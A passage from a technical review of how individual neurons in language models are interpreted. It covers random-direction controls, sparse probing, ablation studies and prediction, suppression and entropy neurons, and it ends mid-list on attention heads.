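Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate them. The standard 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Top examples therefore contain patterns far more often than random sentences do. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but it gives no sign that neurons are more meaningful.

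### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English and occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The top Quora questions and the top sentences from novels therefore come from different regions, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble each other.

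This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why they appear at all. The paper attributes their appearance to local coherence. BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often close together in vector space.

A small example shows how these two causes combine. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates. In Quora, the vectors for questions about songs are near (4, 1) and those for questions about maths are near (1, 4). In Wikipedia, the vectors for text about battles are near (1, −4) and those for text about stadiums are near (0, −1). To sort by a direction, we take each vector's dot product with that direction and sort by the result.

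| Direction | Songs | Maths | Battles | Stadiums | Top on Quora | Top on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Songs | Battles |
| Random, (0.8, 0.6) | 3.8 | 3.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | Songs | Stadiums |

In both corpora, the top examples for each direction share a clear theme, but neither direction represents songs, battles or stadiums. A direction's top examples only show which cluster happens to lie furthest along it.

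To test for local coherence in BERT, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages seem too low to support the paper's conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry.

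They also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top places. The illusion persisted when they removed these unusual questions.

The third cause is that some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. Their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

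### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The paper distinguishes three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in a particular direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is dataset-level, the direction does this only in the region one corpus occupies. If it is local, the sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

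A general name such as "the mathematics neuron" is justified only if the concept is global. To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. They did this for every neuron and each of 915 common tokens.

Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some global directions exist. However, the tokens that most often had steady trends were mainly punctuation and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", rather than anything as specific as song titles.

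Because this test uses the entire corpus rather than ten sentences, it can find trends that the top examples hide. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so even if a neuron follows a global concept, its top ten sentences may have something else in common.

### Does the illusion extend to feed-forward neurons?

The BERT result may not apply to feed-forward neurons. No nonlinear function acts separately on the coordinates of BERT's final vector, so they aren't a privileged basis, and there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The vector at the marker also summarises a whole sentence, whereas a feed-forward neuron has an activation at every token. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs in those layers too, but they left token-level vectors to future work.

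Older evidence from image models suggests that a nonlinearity isn't enough to keep top examples from misleading. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) sorted images by the activation of single hidden units and by random combinations of units, using a handwritten-digit classifier and the image network AlexNet. In both networks, the top images for random combinations seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. But the researchers judged this by eye, without blind annotators or counts.

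*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the feed-forward neurons it studies are less prone to the illusion. These neurons promote one particular next token, and may well behave the same way in any context. The paper also takes its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and each set of top prompts includes at least two kinds. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

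*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity. On that view, neuron 221 responds to songs, dated events and people taking things out, so each name is correct but incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the names may describe clusters that happen to lie far out in the neuron's direction. One could try to test which explanation is right by collecting questions about songs from several new sources and checking whether they activate the neuron more than otherwise similar questions do. For a feed-forward neuron, either explanation is a reason not to trust a name that comes from one corpus.

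### Using more corpora and more of the range

The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several corpora. Shi and colleagues note that this can refute a description that holds for only one corpus, but it can't show that the model uses the direction.

Van der Ben and colleagues tried something similar with sparse autoencoder features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature from examples, and another scored the description by using it to predict activations. They repeated this on the Pile, C4 (a web corpus), Wikipedia and computer code. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score.

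One kind of score on Pythia-160M had a reliability of 0.03 across corpora, −0.02 across random samples from the same corpus, and 0.86 when only the wording of the description changed. So the choice of examples affected the score much more than the wording did.

Some of the variation between corpora could be genuine, because a feature for code should look different on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 both contain general web text, and the ten best-scoring features on each overlapped less than expected by chance. The descriptions remained similar by automatic measures, so this is evidence of unreliable scores rather than a repeat of what happened with neuron 221. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the corpus, how they selected examples, how many independent samples they drew, and at least one measure of stability.

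Another remedy is to read examples from the whole range of activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran labelled news articles through Llama-3.2-3B. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output. They associate neuron 1525 with science and technology. The articles near the top of its range were about technology businesses, such as a company offering Wi-Fi subscription plans, so someone who read only those might have called it a business neuron. Articles near the average activation were about microchips, and those near the bottom mixed in sports and world news.

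They therefore assign each concept to a range of activations, the average for that concept plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The ranges overlapped little for the neurons most strongly associated with a concept, but heavily for the rest. The dataset had only four categories, so finer labels might well have produced more overlap.

Text that strongly activates a neuron can also be generated, rather than found in a corpus. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) does this with an optimisation method. One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to many phrases containing "example", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to garbled strings such as "for eged example", which a corpus would be unlikely to contain. Generated text shows what can activate a neuron, but it doesn't show which inputs usually activate it.

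### Random controls

The BERT study suggests that any method of interpreting neurons should also be tested on random directions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) does this using a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 random directions. As a second control, it shuffles the descriptions among the features, which would expose descriptions vague enough to fit almost anything.

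*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features from models with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A good score therefore doesn't establish that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Real features differ more clearly from random directions in their effects on the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines how sparse autoencoder features change a chatbot's persona when researchers add them to its activations. At three layers, 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed an initial filter had no broadly consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of the random directions produced the effects that the paper links to the chatbot's usual "assistant" character. However, random directions sometimes changed the tone, so this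 evidence also needs a control.

### What a large dataset can guarantee

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how much data is needed to label a neuron. They search a list of candidate concepts for the one that best fits the neuron, which reverses the usual machine learning task of searching for a model that fits human labels. Because of this parallel, the usual theorems about learning from samples apply.

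Suppose we count a neuron as either active or inactive on each input, and measure the fit of a concept by its accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With *n* independently sampled inputs and *m* candidate concepts, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. For 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 percentage points. The winning concept's true accuracy is then at most 4.6 points below that of the best candidate.

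However, accuracy isn't very informative for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, an unrelated neuron that is active 5% of the time will agree with it on about 95% of inputs. Recall, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, is more useful. But only ten of the 10,000 inputs contain the concept, and with *n* = 10 the bound grows to 73 points, which makes it nearly useless.

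To measure how stable a neuron's label is, Yan and colleagues resample the dataset with replacement 100 times and label the neuron each time. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the right concept is among the candidates and fits better than the others by a fixed margin. On ResNet-50, an image network, the most frequent label accounted for an average of 67% of the runs with one labelling method and 79% with another.

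Their experiments cover only image models, and the theorems assume that all the data come from one distribution. That assumption matters because a misleading label can look very stable when the corpus is narrow. For example, if we resampled the Quora questions a hundred times, neuron 221 would probably look like a neuron for songs nearly every time.

### Starting from the weights

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses the weights of GPT-2 small to work out what some of its neurons respond to, with little need for a corpus. The method applies to first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the preceding text, such as its topic or dialect.

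These neurons get their information about earlier tokens through attention. The weight that an attention head gives to an earlier token depends on the token's position and content, divided by a total over the whole text. The total is the difficult part, because it changes with every text. But six of the first layer's heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so their totals are sums of many small terms and vary little. Gibson measures the totals on a single "calibration text" and then treats them as constants. For a fixed current token and position, the six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input is then approximately

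p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the weight for position *i*, and c(tᵢ) is a number computed from the model's weights for the token at that position. A researcher can calculate *c* for every token in the vocabulary and read the tokens with the highest and lowest values.

Neuron 704 has its highest values for tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre" and "NHS", and its lowest for "program", "mom", "color" and "Texas". It appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons that could not be found from that text alone. Gibson found hundreds of such context-sensitive neurons this way.

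On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contribution. It was less accurate for unusual text, and consistently too low for the Bible, which has an abnormal share of very common words. Gibson argues that these findings are less vulnerable to the BERT illusion because they come from the model rather than a dataset. That seems right for the token lists, but the method covers only the first layer, and a person still has to decide what the tokens in each list have in common.

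## How are the neurons that carry a given concept found?

Researchers often know a concept, such as French text, and want to find the neurons that carry it among the hundreds of thousands in a model. This is the reverse of reading a neuron's top examples to identify its concept.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing for this purpose in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. A sparse probe can use only *k* neurons, and the researcher varies *k*.

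### Sparse probing

To look for French neurons, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect passages in several languages, label each one as French or not, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Choose *k* neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 2 × 10²⁴ possible sets of eight, so a shortcut is necessary. A simple one is to keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between French and other text.
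3. Train a linear classifier on those neurons alone. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and predicts "French" if the total is above a threshold.
4. Test the classifier on new passages, then repeat with other values of *k* and other layers.

If a probe that uses one neuron does nearly as well as one that uses a hundred, the concept has something close to a dedicated neuron. If accuracy keeps improving as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread across many of them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements. Their probes did poorly with a few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024, when accuracy reached 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

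A concept that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A model might represent "athlete" with one neuron for each sport, so that only one would be active for any given athlete. It might also represent "living female soccer player" by combining separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe with one neuron would do badly on either concept, even if every neuron involved had a single clear meaning.

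### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of a concept's tokens that activate a neuron. Researchers usually report it with precision, the share of the neuron's activating tokens that have the concept.

Take the earlier example of a neuron that is active on 90% of French tokens and 1% of all others, but suppose that 2% of the corpus is French. Out of 10,000 tokens, 200 are French and activate the neuron 180 times. The other 9,800 activate it 98 times. Recall is 90%, but precision is 180 / 278, or about 65%. The same neuron looks much better or worse in other corpora:

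| Share of French in the corpus | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 11% | 90% | 92% | 0.91 |
| 2% | 90% | 65% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8% | 0.15 |

Gurnee and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Between 11% and 50% of the examples in their datasets were positive, so scores could be inflated for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but in the raw counts titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

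Precision and recall can also show how a neuron's concept differs from the researcher's. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron's concept is broader, or that the neuron is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower concept. In the largest model, a neuron with high recall for passive verbs was also active on neighbouring prepositions. Another neuron had high precision for verbs but low recall, because it did not activate on passive verbs and several other kinds of verb.

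### What the 2023 study found

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and facts about people. They used seven models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and were trained on the Pile. In the best layer for each model and concept, probes using one well-chosen neuron had an average F1 of 0.83, and probes using eight averaged 0.89. With randomly chosen neurons, the averages were 0.57 for one and 0.76 for eight, so a probe using several neurons can score fairly well even if they weren't selected for the concept.

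Researchers found the French neuron with a probe on proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages. The probe used each neuron's average activation over a passage, which can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. The researchers therefore checked the activations token by token and found that the neuron was active on nearly all French tokens and few others. In the smallest model, fixing such a neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, it raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

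They consider these neurons monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove. The French neuron is also active on French names in other languages, and a random sample of text could easily miss a rare second meaning. The probe may also have picked up on parliamentary style or topics, because all the labelled text was parliamentary.

To study the early layers, the researchers chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they compared text ending in the full phrase with text containing only one of the words. Many single neurons distinguished the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but on a wider sample, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

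Adding up the activations of several of these neurons solved the problem. Suppose each of three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on some unrelated phrase, a different one for each neuron. No single neuron identifies "social security", but the sum is 6 for that phrase and only 3 for the others. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum worked roughly this way, and believed it was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

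The scheme suits phrases because no two phrases can end at the same token, so their signals never mix. But superposition also requires more features than neurons. The researchers inferred that this holds from the vast number of phrases and names a model handles, and did not count the features.

### Ranking neurons across a whole domain

A sparse probe finds neurons that distinguish text with a concept from text without it, but it doesn't measure what those neurons add to the residual stream. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead rank neurons by their output and look for those that contribute consistently across a domain such as programming.

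The model first generates answers to a set of problems from the domain. At each generated token, a feed-forward layer's update to the residual stream is the sum of its neurons' outputs. A neuron's contribution is the part of its output that points the same way as this total:

e = a(v · u)

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *v* is the vector it writes, and *u* is the layer's update rescaled to length one. For example, if three neurons write (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0), the vertical parts cancel, so the update is (3, 0) and *u* is (1, 0). The neurons' contributions are their horizontal parts, 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3, the length of the update.

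A few extreme tokens could give a neuron a high average contribution. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues treat the contributions as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. They start from a prior centred on zero, update it with the data, and score the neuron by a cautious estimate of the mean:

score = m − t × s

Here *m* is the estimated mean, *s* is the uncertainty about it, and *t* is about 1.65 for large samples. Under the model, the true mean is above the score with 95% probability. Negative scores count as zero.

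The penalty reflects uncertainty about a neuron's average contribution, which shrinks as data accumulate, so it does little to exclude erratic neurons in a large sample. If two neurons each contribute 0.5 on average over 100 tokens, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2, their scores are 0.45 and 0.17, and the steadier neuron ranks much higher. Over the 98,560 tokens in the programming problems, the scores would be 0.499 and 0.490. The calculation also treats tokens from the same program as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

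The last step excludes neurons that are important for text in general. Wang and colleagues also rank the neurons on Wikipedia articles and skip any that score high there. Without this step, setting five feed-forward neurons per layer to zero in Qwen3-4B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 264% on programming problems and 741% on Wikipedia. With it, suppressing about 97 neurons per layer raised perplexity by 77% on the programming problems and only 3% on Wikipedia.

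### Suppressing code and mathematics neurons

The table shows accuracy before and after Wang and colleagues set the selected feed-forward neurons to zero. They suppressed 1% of the neurons in each layer of the Qwen and OLMo models and 50 neurons per layer in Llama. They selected neurons using MBPP+ for code and MATH-500 for mathematics, so HumanEval+ and AMC test whether the effect carries over to new problems. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

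| Model and suppressed domain | Target tests | Other domain | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, code | MBPP+ 82% → 3%; HumanEval+ 84% → 1% | MATH-500 94% → 85%; AMC 87% → 75% | 81% → 82% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | MATH-500 94% → 29%; AMC 87% → 12% | MBPP+ 82% → 70%; HumanEval+ 84% → 67% | 81% → 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | MATH-500 50% → 9%; AMC 25% → 2% | Not reported | 73% → 70% |
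| OLMo 3.1 32B, mathematics | MATH-500 about 86% → 57%; AMC 80% → 14% | Not reported | 85% → 83% |

The losses are much larger in the target domain, although code and mathematics clearly share some neurons. The statistical method may not be responsible for most of this. Ranking neurons by average activation, with the same filter, lowered Qwen's scores on the two programming tests to 11% and 12%, with similar losses elsewhere. RACE had a clearer advantage in mathematics, where Qwen scored 58% on MATH-500 with the simpler ranking.

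Wang and colleagues also tried a much narrower target, Python comprehensions, which are a compact way of building lists. When they suppressed ten neurons per layer, the number of MBPP+ answers containing a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. They report that the code largely still worked, but their figures cover only the answers that still used a comprehension, so it is unclear whether the model switched to another correct method in the others.

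### Correlated properties

The choice of negative examples largely determines which concept an experiment can isolate, because a neuron can predict a concept by responding to something that tends to accompany it. For example, a probe meant to find a neuron for politicians may find one for people if the negative examples are random words, or one for anything political if they are the names of people who aren't politicians.

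*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) builds this comparison into its measurement of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for computer code. To study Python's "for" loop, Wilam generates one set of prompts that contain the loop and another that uses the word "for" in a different role, such as in a comment. The surrounding code varies at the rates found in real Python files. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the spread of its activations on ordinary code. A neuron that responds only to the word "for" scores about zero.

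Wilam generates everything twice to measure how much the scores change by chance, and shuffles the labels to check that a similar pattern doesn't appear without the concept. Even so, some correlations remain. For compound statements, which include loops, the code around the target didn't match between the two sets.

A neuron may respond to a concept without the model needing it to handle that concept. In Llama 2 7B, *CRANE* tests neurons that an earlier method had selected for being active mainly in one language. Setting the English ones to zero left accuracy on an English test at 45.8%, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 42.5%. *CRANE* instead selects neurons by tracing the model's output backwards. Removing the neurons it selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37% to 22%, so they matter for Vietnamese, but they are hardly specific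 to it, since the English score also fell from 46% to 35%.

The choice of method also matters for programming languages. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), removing the "Python neurons" of Llama-3.1-8B reduced its Python performance by 82.9% when the neurons were chosen with one method, and by 7.7% when they were chosen with the activation-based method that *CRANE* criticises.

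### Redundant neurons

Sparse probes can miss redundant neurons, just as ablations can. Once a probe has one neuron for French, a second neuron with the same information adds little, so the probe may leave it out. Researchers can look for such neurons by removing the ones they have found and repeating the search.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

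They then switched off nearly all the other neurons in those six layers and removed members of the group one at a time. Each removal left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. One neuron alone could reproduce most of the group's effect, but removing it made almost no difference while the other five remained. A researcher who only removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

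By contrast, removing a single neuron from another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Damage from large ablations

Testing whole groups of neurons avoids the problem of redundancy, but removing hundreds or thousands of them can harm a model in ways unrelated to the concept. A program with one broken line usually fails its tests, so a low programming score may reflect a small, general disruption. In the RACE study, Wang and colleagues suppressed five unfiltered "code" neurons per layer in Qwen. Its score on HumanEval+ fell from 84% to zero, but its score on MBPP+ fell only from 82% to 74%. If those neurons carried the ability to program, both scores should have fallen sharply.

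The usual control is to remove an equal number of random neurons, which the RACE experiments don't do. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) includes this control for grammar. Disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. This test is fairly easy to pass, since most random neurons contribute little to any given prediction. It shows that removing just any 1.1% of the neurons wouldn't do the same damage, but the selected neurons could still be important for everything, not just for grammar.

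A stricter control is to remove neurons that are important for a different task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they estimated every neuron's effect on the answer and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of the problem and tested the model on the other tasks.

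On average, this reduced accuracy by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% in the same domain and less than 0.5% in others. It was much weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. General damage can't easily explain why accuracy fell mostly in the domain each set of neurons came from. But the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, so a set found with one task is far from a complete list of the neurons for that domain.

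## What does a neuron do to the model's prediction?

A neuron affects the prediction by adding its value *v*, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Some neurons raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Others barely change the scores directly and instead change how another part of the model works.

### Promoting concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, argue that neurons often promote whole groups of related tokens, such as words for food and drink. They start from the projection of a value through the unembedding. If a neuron adds *a* times *v* to the stream, the score of a token with unembedding vector *e* changes by a(e · v). Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies the token's probability by

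exp(a(e · v))

before the final rescaling. For example, if a = 2 and e · v = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7.

To see whether the promoted tokens have anything in common, the researchers took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 small and of the Wikipedia model from the 2020 study of feed-forward memories. Graduate students read each neuron's 30 top tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four. They did the same for random vectors and for the summed output of whole layers.

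| Source of the top tokens | Share that fit a concept, Wikipedia model | Share that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 23% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole layers, not counting common words and punctuation | 20% | 12% |

One value in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fit no concept that the students could identify. The random vectors, which are a useful control, did worse than the table suggests, because every pattern in those from the Wikipedia model consisted of names.

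The word "promoting" in the title also implies that neurons raise a token's score, but a token can reach the top of the ranking because neurons lower the scores of its rivals. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest contributions in each layer of GPT-2 medium. When a token took the lead and kept it to the end, these contributions raised its score by an average of 1.3, and the largest raised it by an average of 8.5. When a leading token lost its place, the average change was +0.1, so it usually lost because other tokens' scores rose more, not because the layer lowered its score. The evidence from the Wikipedia model is weaker, since the average change was close to zero in both cases.

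They also picked ten values whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed those neurons' activations at 3, and had GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead chose ten neurons using automatic toxicity ratings of the top tokens, the share fell only to 52.7%. A harmless-looking list of tokens is therefore not enough to predict how much a neuron will reduce toxicity.

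### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

In the last few layers of both models, Geva and colleagues found some strongly negative contributions to the leading token's score. Gurnee and colleagues studied this more systematically in their GPT-2 models with different starting weights. They calculated each neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary and classified neurons by the shape of that distribution, using three statistics:

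- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is high if the neuron changes many scores by different amounts.
- Skew is positive if the most extreme effects are increases and negative if they are decreases.
- Kurtosis is high if a few extreme effects account for most of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

The last two come from dividing each effect's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, raising the result to the third power for skew or the fourth for kurtosis, and averaging. Here is what they look like for three imaginary neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

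| Type | Effect on the scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition neuron | Raises 500 tokens by 0.5 and lowers the other 500 by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Real neurons are less tidy, but Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of each type in GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

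The types appear at different depths. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point, with a sudden shift to suppression neurons near the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, which might have produced the pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights and found largely the same results. They conclude that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts, which refines the 2022 account.

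Activations can mislead, as suppression neurons show. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who studied only its activations might therefore call it a neuron that produces years, when its direct effect is the opposite. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same tokens, and their errors may partly cancel, which would give a better estimate of how likely a year is.

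In gated models, these labels hold only when the activation is positive.

### Entropy neurons

Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron with a large value vector ought to be useful. Gurnee and colleagues were therefore surprised by a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium whose weights were among the largest in the model, but whose effect on the token scores had the lowest variance of any neuron. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow the last layer, so the neuron had to work through the normalisation.

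The final normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding reads it. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, the rescaling shrinks everything else to compensate. Suppose the stream has four coordinates, the vocabulary contains only "Rome" and "Italy", and their scores are three times the first and second coordinates. Nothing reads the fourth. We normalise by dividing by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate:

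| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0, 8) |
| Root mean square | 2.24 | 4.58 |
| Score for "Rome" | 5.37 | 2.62 |
| Score for "Italy" | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 94% | 79% |

"Rome" is still ahead, but by less. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens, has gone up, which is why neurons that work this way are called entropy neurons.

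Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. Higher values greatly increased the divisor in the normalisation and the entropy of the model's prediction, but mostly didn't change the rank of the correct token. Another neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. In some cases, however, a higher activation reduced the entropy. Fixing an activation at an unusual value also doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text.

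Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism at natural activations. They first checked whether the unembedding ignores some directions. In GPT-2 small, one can choose 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and order them, from largest to smallest effect, by how much a step along each changes the token scores. The change is close to zero for about the last dozen, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

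Then they ablated neurons by fixing each one at its average, and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They repeated this while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value, which blocks the indirect route. For 100 random neurons, blocking it made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

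An even more direct test is to remove the normalisation, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) does with a version of GPT-2 medium fine-tuned to work without it. In the original model, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered the entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, ablating them changed neither. This is some of the cleanest evidence for a mechanism in this field, although the 3% effect is modest.

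### When models use entropy neurons

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one web text, for instance, the model incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron reduced the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues studied this in repeated text, where models tend to be very confident. They repeated a sequence of 100 tokens and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first occurrence. The entropy on the second occurrence fell by up to 70%. They traced part of the rise in activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level on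 the first occurrence.

The same study describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which change the scores directly. Each raises or lowers tokens' scores in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. When the context gives a model little information, a sensible guess is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, and these neurons move the prediction towards or away from that guess. One in Pythia 410M moves the prediction closer by suppressing common tokens, because the model on average predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

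*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons. Large weights are therefore not a reliable way to find entropy neurons, and it's safer to look for neurons whose values the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after the further training that turns it into an assistant. It selects ten neurons in the last layer by their weights and finds largely the same ones in both versions of the model. It concludes that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because a neuron can keep the same output weights but become active more often, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

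### Switching off attention heads

Neurons can also act through attention. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the shares add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. Heads often put nearly all of their attention on the first token, a special marker that begins every text. In GPT-2 medium, the median head copies about 19 times less from this marker than from an average token, so attending to the marker nearly switches the head off.

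Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The neuron becomes active and adds its value to the residual stream.
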